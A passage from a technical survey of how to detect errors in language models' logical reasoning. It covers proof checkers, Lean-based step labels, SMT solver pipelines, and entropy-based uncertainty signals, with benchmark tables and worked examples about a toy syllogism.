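| o3 | 53% | 80% | 1.7 | 46% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% | 2.5 | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 21% | 60% | 5.7 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 3.0 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 16% | 4.0 | 86% |

The repairs raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points across all 24 models. DeepSeek R1-0528 gained the most, at 39 points, while GPT-4o gained 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 6. The repairs help most when a model often finds the right argument but writes it down badly. GPT-4o gained little because it seldom found the right argument, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained little because it seldom wrote the argument badly.

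The share of syntax slips is probably too high for the weaker models, because the checker repairs syntax before it evaluates the proof but stops checking for other slips at the first substantive failure. A proof that fails early may contain many later slips that the checker never counts.

After repair, text that the checker couldn't parse accounted for a minority of the remaining failures for most models and none for Claude Opus 4.5. The other failures included formulas missing from the assumption base, misapplied rules, wrong conclusions and undefined names. In gap-filling, unparseable text made up most of the first errors for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 30% to 60% for middle-ranking models, and none for GPT-5.2. These shares count only the first error in each proof, and fixing that error may reveal another of a different type.

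The two checkers' scores differ even more on a harder writing task about faulty circuits. The premises state what each gate outputs if it works properly and list observations that could not all be true if every gate worked. The model must prove that at least one gate is faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44% under the strict checker and 94% under the instrumented one. GPT-5.2 scored 12% and 87%, and GPT-5.1 scored 3% and 82%.

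GPT-5.2's error rate on this task is thus 88% with the strict checker and 13% with the instrumented one. The choice matters for research on error signals, because a signal that mostly detected misplaced brackets could do very well against the strict results and still be useless for finding bad reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue for tolerating slips because even a brilliant logician would make them in an unfamiliar language, but they also argue for strictness because NDL is simple and the prompt includes its rules and several examples. I don't expect one standard to suit everyone. A user who needs a proof that other software will accept has to use the strict checker, while the instrumented one is better for judging whether the argument works.

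The instrumented checker still rejects some arguments that need only a small addition. A DeepSeek model wrote a proof by cases in which the first case led to the goal and the second to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one more line would have completed the proof, but the checker rejected it.

For some of the hardest problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou drop the named rules. Each step has the form "p from p₁, …, pₙ", with at most five supporting formulas, and fails if a solver finds that those formulas could all be true while p is false. `(~B) from premise-1, premise-2, premise-3` would pass as a single step, but `B from premise-4` would fail because Max could be neither a lempus nor bright. Without the limit of five, a model could cite all the premises and write a one-line "proof" of any goal that followed from them.

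### Language models as proof checkers

A language model might be able to check a proof that no program can read. ProofGrid tests this with 300 NDL proofs, half of them faulty. A theorem prover produced 38 of the proofs, some with errors added afterward, and four language models produced the rest. The model being tested must decide whether each proof is correct and, if it rejects the proof, identify the line and type of the first error.

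| Model | Verdict correct | Verdict and first error correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 46% | 23% |

GPT-4o's scores differ by 28 points, or about 84 proofs. Therefore, for more than half of the 150 faulty proofs, it correctly rejected the proof but misidentified the first error or its type. As with Max, it gave the right label for the wrong reason.

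Some models hardly distinguished good proofs from bad ones. DeepSeek V3 rejected 97% of the 300 proofs, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84%. Models also sometimes accept a step in one proof and reject the same kind of step in another.

Even the strongest models did poorly at checking long proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four of them 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, nine of which contained a single inserted error. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, judging 69% of the proofs correctly, but always answering "correct" would have scored 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. The margins of error are about 13 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the four could usefully replace a proof-checking program, whose work grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

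When a model rejects a proof, a longer explanation of the error is some indication that the rejection is wrong. DeepSeek V3 used 281 characters on average to describe an error when its judgment was correct and 424 when it had rejected a valid proof. The difference was statistically reliable for five models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report it as Cliff's delta, which converts to AUROC by adding one and halving. This gives 0.65 for Grok 3, 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.71 for DeepSeek V3, 0.76 for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 0.77 for o3-mini. Length is a useful signal for something so easy to measure, but it only helps to sort rejections and doesn't help find faulty proofs that the model accepts.

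Wrong proofs also tended to be longer than correct ones on the circuit problems. Some of this difference probably reflects the size of the problem rather than the quality of the proof, because larger problems are harder to solve and need longer proofs.

### Step labels for reasoning in prose

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* could check prose because PrOntoQA's sentences follow a small grammar. A program parses each sentence of the model's reasoning into a logical formula, then tests whether it follows from the premises and earlier steps. "Every lempus is bright, so Max is bright" would fail this test, as line 2 did. The method works only when the model keeps to the expected sentence patterns, so it doesn't extend to ordinary mathematical writing.

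In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) give Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 a theorem and have it write a numbered proof. The model writes each step twice, once as a sentence and once as a tactic, which is a command in the proof assistant Lean. The researchers don't show it Lean's response, because the model might then repair the mistakes they want to collect.

Lean compiles the proof, and the first tactic that fails marks the first wrong step. A second model reads the error message and judges whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. If it is only in the code, the model can try once to repair it. If the proof compiles, the model checks that the prose matches the formal steps. The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them labelled incorrect, and 152,005 labelled steps.

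Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the labels by asking another model, Claude Opus 5, to find the first error in each of 99 proofs without seeing the labels. Claude disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A Lean step can fail for many reasons besides a mathematical error, such as a misapplied library theorem or an automated tactic that cannot complete the step.

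They therefore removed the proofs whose first failure was classed as a formalization problem. In those classes, the judge had found 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound. But it also found 13 of 30 sound in each of the two largest classes they kept, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. If the judge's verdicts are correct and the other remaining classes are similar, about 43% of the proofs labelled incorrect have a sound step marked as their first error. If these proofs also contain no other error, the earlier formula for wrong labels gives a perfect detector of faulty proofs a measured AUROC of only about 0.77.

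The labels are still useful for training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 held-out proofs before training on them and 74.7% after. When trained instead on PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels, it reached 60.3%. Training on the labels also improved the model more than training on PRM800K did on three of four outside benchmarks.

The trained model beat Claude Sonnet 5 on the held-out proofs, 74.7% to 71.7%, but trailed it by 14 points at judging proofs of olympiad problems. Some of the gain on the held-out proofs may come from learning which steps tend to fail in Lean. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed with the answer key on the same 26 of the 200 proofs. Those proofs may be unusually hard, or their labels may be wrong.

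LeanPRM labels every step after the first failure as incorrect. In the faulty proof about Max, it would therefore label line 3 incorrect, even though line 3 follows from premise-2 and line 1. This label would penalize a signal that correctly gave line 3 low uncertainty. Scoring only the location of the first wrong step avoids this problem but ignores any later errors.

### Dependencies, and steps that compile with the wrong meaning

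A dependency graph records which earlier statements each step of a proof relies on, so it can show which later steps an error affects. *PROOFFLOW* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses one to translate existing proofs into Lean. One language model builds the graph, another turns each step into a separate Lean lemma whose only premises are the statements that step relies on, and a third tries to prove the lemma.

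In the faulty proof about Max, line 3 depends on line 1 and premise-2 but not on line 2, so the graph would confine the error to line 2. But ProofFlow would not accept that graph as it stands, because it requires every step except the conclusion to support another step.

The restricted premises also prevent shortcuts. If Lean can use everything that came before, it may prove a step by a different route from the one in the text. In one example, the third lemma was supposed to rely on the second, but the program proved it from the first instead. The formal proof was valid but did not test the original argument.

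Cabral and colleagues tried several methods on 184 undergraduate problems, allowing up to five attempts to correct code that failed to compile. These are the results for the stronger set of models:

| Method | Lemma statements that compile | Steps that compile with a proof | Whole proofs that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow with the dependency graph | 93.9% | 74.2% | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow without restricted dependencies | 93.6% | 68.1% | 35.3% |
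| Whole proof translated at once | – | – | 14.1% |
| One step at a time, using tactics | – | 10.5% | 0.5% |

The first column is an easy test to pass, because Lean accepts a lemma with a placeholder in place of its proof. If steps failed independently, fewer than one proof in ten would pass, given about eight steps per proof and a 74.2% success rate per step. The actual share is higher, so the failures must cluster in certain proofs.

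Failing to prove a step does not show that the step is wrong. When ProofFlow can't prove a lemma, it tries to prove the negation. If that works, it classifies the step as an error in the original text, and otherwise as a failure of the model that writes the Lean proofs. It classified 2.2% of 1,737 steps as errors in the text and 5.6% as failures of the model.

This test could miss the error about Max, depending on what the program negates. The lempus rule implies neither "Max is bright" nor "Max is not bright", so a program that negated only the conclusion would treat the bad step as a failure of the prover. If the program instead negated the claim that the rule implies the conclusion, a single counterexample would reveal the error.

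A step can also compile because its formal version states something different from the written step. Suppose the model writes "every lempus is bright, so Max is bright", but pairs it with a Lean proof of "if Max is a lempus, then Max is bright". Lean accepts the proof because the conditional follows directly from the premise, and the invalid written step is labeled "correct".

Mismatches of this sort were common in ProofFlow, where a language model judged whether each Lean statement matched its sentence. In the best setup, the translation failed for 38.9% of the steps. Only 6.1% of the statements failed to compile, so roughly a third of all steps had a statement that compiled but was judged unfaithful. The exact share depends on the model's scoring, which gives a statement zero if any part has a major inconsistency.

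The LeanPRM audit, with one disputed proof in 52, suggests a much lower rate of bad steps labelled correct, but the rates aren't comparable because its judge looked for errors in the prose and did not compare each sentence with its Lean step. A correct sentence paired with an irrelevant but valid tactic would have passed. Lean can establish that a formal step is valid, but a person or another fallible model must still decide whether it matches the sentence.

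## Errors in translating sentences into logic, and what a solver reveals

Like Lean, a solver cannot check whether formulas match the original sentences. But some bad translations cause visible problems when the solver runs them, such as a crash or a contradiction, which a user can treat as signs of error.

### From sentences to an answer

The pipeline of translating text into formulas for a solver goes back to two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC. The main alternative is chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step in ordinary language.

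For the three premises about Max, the model might write this program in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers such as Z3:

```
(declare-sort Animal 0)
(declare-const Max Animal)
(declare-fun Wumpus (Animal) Bool)
(declare-fun Tumpus (Animal) Bool)
(declare-fun Bright (Animal) Bool)

(assert (forall ((x Animal)) (=> (Wumpus x) (Tumpus x))))
(assert (forall ((x Animal)) (=> (Tumpus x) (not (Bright x)))))
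(assert (Wumpus Max))

(push 1)
(assert (Bright Max))
(check-sat)              ; unsat
(pop 1)
(assert (not (Bright Max)))
(check-sat)              ; sat
```

Each `assert` adds a formula, and `check-sat` tests whether all the formulas so far can be true together. The program first adds the query, "Max is bright", to the premises. The solver returns `unsat` because the premises entail that Max is not bright. The program then removes the query with `pop` and adds its negation. The solver returns `sat`, so the premises are consistent with Max not being bright. Together, the two results give the answer "false".

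| Premises plus the query | Premises plus its negation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | true |
| unsat | sat | false |
| sat | sat | unknown |
| unsat | unsat | the premises contradict each other |

Z3 can also return `unknown`, which means that it could not decide whether the formulas can all be true together. This differs from the label "unknown", which requires two definite `sat` results. A pipeline that confused the two would report a solver failure as a fact about the premises.

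A model can write ordinary logical formulas and leave a fixed program to convert them into SMT-LIB, the solver's language. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) do this in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, and ask the model to put each formula next to the English sentence it translates.

### Warning signs that cost nothing extra

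Running the program produces several error signals:

| Signal | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Parse failure | A missing bracket after `(Wumpus Max)` | The output is not a valid program |
| Undeclared symbol | A rule uses `Tumpus`, but no line declares it | The translation is incomplete or changes its vocabulary |
| Timeout | The solver reaches its time limit without a result | The problem is too hard for the solver, or the translation is needlessly complicated |
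| Contradictory premises | Both checks return `unsat` | The translation is wrong, or the text contradicts itself |
| Unexpected "unknown" | Both checks return `sat` for a question that should have a definite answer | A premise is missing, too weak or mistranslated |

Suppose the text includes the distractor "every lempus is bright" and the model wrongly adds `(assert (Lempus Max))`. The formulas now imply both that Max is bright and that he is not. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the premises entail even "Max is cold". A pipeline that only checked the premises with the negated query would get `unsat` and answer "true" to any question. The second check would also return `unsat`, which reveals the contradiction.

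Timeouts are the hardest of these signals to interpret, because no program can settle every question in first-order logic. Prolog, another logic program, can loop forever on two harmless rules such as "every wumpus is a tumpus" and "every tumpus is a wumpus". Wang and colleagues prevent this by making Prolog store its intermediate results.

A solver's answer of "unknown" proves that something went wrong only if the user knows that the right answer is "true" or "false". On a benchmark with all three labels, it is still a useful hint, because losing a premise can turn "true" or "false" into "unknown" but can never turn "true" into "false".

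### A clean run with a wrong answer

Now suppose the model reverses one rule and translates "every wumpus is a tumpus" as "every tumpus is a wumpus":

> ∀x (Tumpus(x) → Wumpus(x))

The program parses, every symbol is declared, and the premises are consistent. Both checks return `sat`, because Max could be a wumpus that is a tumpus and not bright, or a wumpus that is not a tumpus and is bright. The pipeline therefore returns "unknown", although the right answer is "false".

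The same bad translation gives the right label for some other questions:

| Query | Correct label | Label with the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a wumpus | true | true |
| Max is a tumpus | true | unknown |
| Max is bright | false | unknown |
| Max is cold | unknown | unknown |

This translation would pass a benchmark whose questions were only about wumpuses and cold. In their survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) list this among the weaknesses of judging translations by their labels, and add that a wrong label doesn't show which sentence the model mistranslated.

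The solver can't detect the reversal because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. Replacing `Wumpus` with `P1` and `Tumpus` with `P2` throughout wouldn't change the result. Brunello and colleagues therefore argue that we can judge a formula only relative to its symbols, a statement of what each symbol means, and any background facts the reader is supposed to know. In their example, people know that no cube is a tetrahedron, but a solver needs a formula that states this. Without that formula, the solver can't determine from a faithful translation of "A is a cube" whether A is a tetrahedron.

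A sentence can also have several correct translations. "Every student passed some exam" could be translated using a relation between students and exams, or a single property, "passed some exam". The single property can't express which exam a student passed, so if a later premise mentions a particular exam, the solver may be unable to connect the two sentences. Each translation would look fine on its own, and the error would appear only when the solver combined them.

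### Accuracy with and without a solver

Ganguly and colleagues compared five models' direct answers with the answers that Z3 computed from their SMT-LIB programs. Three of the datasets are the deduction benchmarks described earlier. The fourth, StrategyQA, has yes/no questions that depend on general knowledge, so the model must supply the premises as well as translate them. Each cell gives direct accuracy and then solver accuracy, in percent:

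| Model | StrategyQA | PrOntoQA (true statements only) | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 / 79.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 88.9 / 94.2 | 94.5 / 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.9 / 67.2 | 100 / 45.0 | 80.6 / 58.0 | 93.3 / 59.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85.8 / 77.6 | 99.4 / 74.4 | 94.2 / 49.4 | 92.5 / 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9 / 53.6 | 98.2 / 90.0 | 49.0 / 66.6 | 90.1 / 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 67.6 / 45.0 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 40.6 / 75.4 | 90.2 / 73.2 |

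The published difference column gives direct accuracy minus solver accuracy, except for DeepSeek R1 on FOLIO, where the sign is reversed. The abstract gives solver accuracy minus direct accuracy, so the solver's best result appears as +34.8% there but as −0.3480 in the table.

The solver improved accuracy in only four of the 20 comparisons, three of them on ProofWriter. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 40.6% to 75.4%. But ProofWriter was a two-way choice here, so 40.6% is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, and the model's direct answers must have suffered from some systematic problem. o3-mini is better evidence that a solver can help a competent model, since its errors on roughly 500 questions fell from 55 to 29. The DeepSeek R1 result on ProofWriter comes from an incomplete run, and Ganguly and colleagues advise ignoring it.

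The largest drop was DeepSeek V3's on PrOntoQA, from 100% to 45.0%, but FOLIO was the only dataset on which all five models did worse with the solver. o3-mini's accuracy there fell from 94.5% to 50.0%. Each FOLIO score is based on only 90 to 112 questions, but sampling error can't explain a drop that large. Four of the five solver pipelines did no better on FOLIO than always answering "true" would have. Gemini 2.0 Flash got none of the 42 false statements right, and DeepSeek V3 got 5 of 42. o3-mini instead did badly on true statements, getting only 20 of 67 right, compared with 36 of 45 false ones.

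Ganguly and colleagues attribute the missed false statements to models failing to write formulas that are unsatisfiable when they should be. The reversed rule shows how this could happen, because it allows the premises and "Max is bright" to all be true together. A pipeline that checked only for this and counted `sat` as "true" would answer "true", whereas the two checks would have given "unknown". One lost or reversed premise could then make the pipeline label a false statement true, without the "unknown" that would have signalled a possible error.

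The PrOntoQA column hides a similar bias because it covers only true statements, so a pipeline that always answered "true" would score 100%. On a separate set of 258 true and 242 false statements, DeepSeek R1's solver pipeline classified every statement as false and scored 48.4%, while the model's direct answers were all correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's pipeline scored 99.8% on the true-only statements, but it classified 94 of the 242 false statements in the mixed set as true.

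### When the text includes noise or a negation

Hoppe and colleagues show that the kind of translation mistake determines whether the solver gives any warning. They used LogicBench, a set of 520 questions covering nine forms of inference, and sent the translations to the theorem prover Vampire. When a translation didn't parse, their basic pipeline answered "true" or "false" at random.

Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the solver pipeline's average accuracy by 4 to 11 points, while the average accuracy of direct and chain-of-thought answers stayed at 73% to 74%. Encyclopedic facts did little harm, apparently because models left them out of the translation. Sentences that looked like logic did more harm because models tried to formalize them and often wrote invalid code. The most common mistake with tautologies such as "True is not false" was using symbols for true and false that the target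 language did not define.

GPT-4o-mini's translations parsed 98% of the time on the original questions but 74% of the time when the text included one irrelevant logical sentence. When they parsed, 80% of the answers were right. Parse failures are visible, so we can use them to flag errors. With no other signal, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.64. The AUROC would be higher if the pipeline didn't guess when a translation fails to parse, because half of those guesses are right by luck.

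Counterfactual premises, where an added "not" reverses the correct answer, caused mistakes that the parser could not detect. GPT-4o-mini's translations parsed 99% of the time, but accuracy fell from 84% to 64%, presumably because the formulas often mishandled the negation. As a predictor of wrong answers, parse failure was no better than chance here, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

The choice of logical notation also matters, although no notation was best for every model. Hoppe and colleagues tested textbook logic, a variant that marks variables with a question mark, and TPTP, a notation designed for theorem provers. On the original questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 12 points higher with TPTP than with textbook logic. Counterfactual premises lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 12 points in TPTP and 20 in textbook logic, even though the model made more syntax errors in TPTP. A model can therefore translate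 more faithfully into a notation in which it makes more syntax errors.

### Stronger models and longer deductions

Solvers seem to add much less on standard benchmarks now that models reason better. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt, with no repairs or voting. All four models scored 100% on PrOntoQA with either method. On ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about putting objects in order, the results were:

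| Model | ProofWriter, chain of thought | ProofWriter, solver | LogicalDeduction, chain of thought | LogicalDeduction, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (R1) | 96.9% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.6% |

In 2023, Logic-LM reported gains of about 12 points over chain of thought on these two benchmarks with GPT-4. The comparison is not exact because Logic-LM also used repairs, but chain of thought is now so accurate that there is almost no room for such a gain. Three of the models had the same solver accuracy on ProofWriter, or about eight errors in 600 questions. The errors may have a shared cause, such as wrong labels or a fault in the program that converts the formulas.

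These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ganguly and colleagues, whose DeepSeek R1 pipeline scored 48.4% on mixed PrOntoQA statements. The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of R1. Wang and colleagues also asked for simple formulas instead of a complete SMT-LIB program and included three worked examples. A solver pipeline's low score may therefore reflect its prompt and required output format more than the model's ability to translate.

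Wang and colleagues also tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest often wrote formulas that the solver couldn't parse, and small versions of DeepSeek R1 tried to solve the problem in prose instead. Models with 14 billion parameters or more usually wrote valid formulas, and their remaining errors were mostly errors of meaning. Parse failures are therefore most informative for weak models, since they can account for very few of the errors when a model's formulas almost always run.

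Solvers still had an advantage on longer deductions. Wang and colleagues generated problems that needed up to 17 steps. The solver pipeline and chain of thought were nearly equal up to five steps, but the solver led by 5 points at six to nine steps and by 14 points at 14 to 17. The solver pipeline kept 76.7% of its accuracy from the shortest problems to the longest, while chain of thought kept 62.2%. The solver's advantage is probably real, because the researchers had discarded any problem for which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the label, which should have favoured chain of thought.

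Translations get worse as problems get longer, because the model has more predicates to define and reuse consistently, while the solver's deductions remain just as reliable. If the model writes `Tumpus` in one rule and `Tumpuses` in another, and declares both, the program runs but the solver can't derive that Max is not bright.

Irrelevant rules and facts harmed the solver pipeline less than chain of thought in this study, the reverse of what Hoppe and colleagues found. As the noise increased, chain of thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and the solver pipeline from 86.7% to 83.7%. The most likely explanation for the difference between the studies is that many of the models Hoppe and colleagues tested failed to produce valid code when the text contained noise. A model that can write valid formulas may translate the irrelevant rules too, but the solver can reach the answer without them.

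### What error messages can repair

Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model, which revises its formulas. This works well for syntax errors. Hoppe and colleagues allowed up to three revisions and compared a bare "parsing error" with a message that identified the faulty part of the formula. For Llama 3.1 70B on questions with encyclopedic noise, detailed messages raised the share of parseable translations from 78% to 97%.

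Accuracy fell slightly after the repairs, from 72% to 70%. Before them, 80% of the answers from translations that parsed were right. Assuming those translations stayed the same, only about a third of the repaired ones gave the right answer, which is worse than the random guesses they replaced. No kind of feedback consistently raised accuracy across models and types of noise. For GPT-4o-mini, detailed messages raised accuracy by 4 points with logical noise and lowered it by 4 points with encyclopedic noise.

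Error messages can reveal a missing bracket, but not a reversed rule. If the model got the sentence's meaning wrong, the repaired formula will contain the same mistake in valid syntax. In the Llama example, the AUROC of parse failure falls from about 0.63 before the repairs to 0.51 after them, because most of the translations that used to fail now run, so parse failure no longer distinguishes them from the rest.

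Hoppe and colleagues also tried warning the model about likely errors of meaning. Their program looked for predicates or names that appear only in the query, predicates used with inconsistent numbers of arguments, and names with similar spellings. It would flag a query about `Bright` if none of the premises mentioned brightness, and probably the pair `Tumpus` and `Tumpuses`. It would not flag the reversed rule, which uses the right names with the right number of arguments. GPT-4o-mini's translations of the original questions triggered 161 warnings, and one revision resolved 54 of them. The warnings did not reliably improve accuracy either.

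Repairs are still worthwhile when the user needs a program that runs, but the pipeline should record which translations needed them, since this takes almost no storage. On the same assumption as before, marking every Llama translation that failed at the first attempt as uncertain would give a modest AUROC of about 0.69, even after the repairs.

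## Token probabilities and grammar statistics as error signals

A reversed rule can parse and run without causing a solver error. But the model may have given the correct rule almost as much probability as the reversed one, and this can show in the probabilities of the reversed rule's tokens. A user can also ask the model for many translations of the same text and measure how much their grammar varies.

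### Entropy and perplexity

At each position in the text, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Token entropy measures how widely it spreads that probability:

> H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each.

Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token it wrote. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so a text with perplexity 4 is as unpredictable, on average, as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens.

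Averages like these can be tiny for formal text because the syntax fixes most of the tokens. Consider this line:

```
(assert (forall ((x Animal)) (=> (Wumpus x) (Tumpus x))))
```

Suppose each bracket, name and keyword is one token, for a total of 23 tokens, and the model is unsure only whether `Wumpus` or `Tumpus` comes first, with equal probability. That token has an entropy of 1 bit and the others have zero, so the average is 0.043 bits per token and the perplexity is 1.03. In the English sentence "every wumpus is a tumpus", one such uncertain word in five would give an average of 0.2 bits. In the complete program about Max, with its 121 symbols, the average would be 0.008 bits.

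Dividing by length makes the averages small, but it would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged if every program had the same length. The difficulty is that programs differ in length and harmless choices also add entropy. For example, a model might be equally likely to call the variable `x` or `a`, or to declare wumpuses before or after tumpuses. A correct program with three such choices would have three times the total entropy of the program that might contain a reversed rule. Entropy also can't reveal an error that the model makes confidently.

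### Token measures on four datasets

Ganguly and colleagues tested token measures on the SMT-LIB programs that DeepSeek V3 wrote, because it was the only one of their five models that supplied token probabilities. Besides entropy and perplexity, they tried kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate a distribution. These are the AUROC values:

| Dataset | Wrong outputs | Entropy | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
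|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 32.8% | 0.587 | 0.618 | 0.623 |
| PrOntoQA (true statements only) | 55.0% | 0.562 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| ProofWriter | 42.0% | 0.517 | 0.589 | 0.566 |
| FOLIO | 65.1% | 0.700 | 0.561 | 0.555 |

The error rates were calculated backwards from the published abstention results. In the first three rows, they match DeepSeek V3's solver accuracy exactly. The last row is matched to FOLIO only by elimination, and its error rate differs from the 40.4% of wrong outputs that the accuracy figures imply for FOLIO, so the 0.700 warrants some caution.

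If the first three rows cover about 500 questions each, as the matching error rates suggest, the margin of error is about 0.05. Entropy on ProofWriter is then indistinguishable from chance. Perplexity probably carries a little information, but its practical value is limited. Rejecting the 40% of ProofWriter outputs with the highest perplexity lowered the error rate from 42% to 36%, even though the researchers chose the best cut-off they found on the same data.

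The answer itself, a much cruder signal, detects errors about as well as the token measures. On StrategyQA, DeepSeek V3's solver pipeline answered "true" too often, and flagging every "true" answer would give an AUROC of 0.64, higher than any of the token measures. On ProofWriter, flagging every "false" answer would give 0.54, above entropy but not above the other two measures. Every PrOntoQA statement was true, so flagging "false" answers identifies every error. A user would need some labelled examples to learn which answer to distrust, but would not need token probabilities.

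Averaging also discards the location of the uncertainty, which may matter more than the amount. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, studied this in reasoning written as prose. They drew five answers to each question from a model and compared several ways of choosing one. One of their tests used analytical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which are puzzles with explicit rules. The models were two small ones trained to imitate DeepSeek R1:

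| How to choose among the five answers | Llama 8B version | Qwen 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average accuracy) | 43% | 55% |
| Lowest average entropy | 42% | 51% |
| Fewest abrupt jumps in entropy between steps | 46% | 62% |
| Most variation in entropy over the whole answer | 49% | 62% |

For the last two methods, Gwak and colleagues split each answer into steps at blank lines and averaged the entropy within each step. They counted a change between neighbouring steps as an abrupt jump if it differed from the average change by more than three standard deviations. On mathematics problems, the entropy of correct answers tended to fluctuate at first and later fall towards zero, while the entropy of wrong answers stayed noisy.

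The researchers originally expected good reasoning to have even entropy throughout, but reversed this prediction after seeing the mathematics results. The LSAT results are better evidence for the reversed prediction because they agree with a direction already found elsewhere. However, they compare answers to the same question, so they don't measure how well the pattern would separate right from wrong outputs across different questions. The pattern may not carry over to SMT-LIB programs, where entropy could jump simply because the model has finished a bracket and has to choose a name.

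### Counting grammar rules

Ganguly and colleagues propose looking at the structure of many programs instead of the tokens of one. A grammar is a list of rules for building a text from parts. A simplified one for formulas might be:

```
formula  ->  (=> formula formula)
formula  ->  (or formula formula)
formula  ->  (not formula)
formula  ->  (predicate x)
```

In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol, such as `formula`, add up to 1. "Context-free" means that these probabilities don't depend on where in the text the symbol occurs. The method has six steps:

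1. Ask the model for 100 SMT-LIB programs for the same question, allowing up to ten attempts at each.
2. Parse the programs and record every grammar rule they use.
3. Count how often each rule occurs and how often its symbol occurs.
4. Estimate each rule's probability as (rule count + 1) / (symbol count + number of rules for that symbol).
5. Calculate the entropy of each symbol from the probabilities of its rules, with the same formula as for tokens.
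6. Average the entropies, giving more weight to symbols that occur more often.

The result is the grammar entropy. Adding 1 to each count, called Laplace smoothing, keeps a rule that happened not to occur from getting a probability of zero.

Grammar entropy gives all 100 programs a single score, so it can flag a question but can't identify which programs are wrong. A hundred samples will almost certainly include any translation that the model writes 5% of the time, with only a 0.6% chance of missing it, but they have a 37% chance of missing one that it writes 1% of the time.

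Another statistic is the spectral radius, which measures how deeply the rules tend to nest. If the grammar has only one symbol, the spectral radius is the average number of formulas directly inside a formula. For example, if 20% of formulas are implications with two formulas inside, 10% are negations with one, and the rest contain none, it is 0.5. With several symbols, it is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of a matrix of such averages. When the spectral radius is below 1, the grammar produces formulas of finite average size. The paper's main text reports that the spectral radius falls as the sampling temperature rises, but its appendix reports that it generally increases with temperature.

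### Five translations of one sentence

Suppose a model translates "every wumpus is a tumpus" five times. Without the "for every x", its translations are W → T twice, ¬W ∨ T once, and T → W twice. The formula ¬W ∨ T ("it is not a wumpus or it is a tumpus") is equivalent to W → T. The two T → W translations are wrong because they reverse the implication.

The outermost connective is an arrow in four translations and an "or" in one. Before smoothing, its entropy is:

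> −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

All of this entropy comes from the harmless rewording. The two reversed rules still have an arrow with one predicate on each side, so correcting them would not change any of the counts. Here are four possible sets of five translations:

| Translations | Number wrong | Entropy of the connective | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five W → T | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
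| Four W → T, one ¬W ∨ T | 0 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Two W → T, one ¬W ∨ T, two T → W | 2 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Five T → W | 5 | 0 | 0.59 |

The second set has higher entropy than the fourth, even though all its translations are correct and all those in the fourth are wrong. Smoothing doesn't change how the sets rank by entropy. It adds 0.59 bits to the sets with identical translations because it counts each option one extra time. With 100 translations in the same proportions as the third set, smoothing would raise the entropy only from 0.72 to 0.73, but it can still matter for symbols that rarely occur.

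Including the predicate names as grammar rules would not solve the problem. Each translation uses each name once, so the counts would be five and five whichever way the arrow points. To capture the direction, the grammar would need separate symbols for the left and right sides of an arrow. In the third set, W would then be on the left in two of the four implications and T in the other two, which gives 1 bit of entropy. The set with five reversed implications would still have zero entropy and so look certain.

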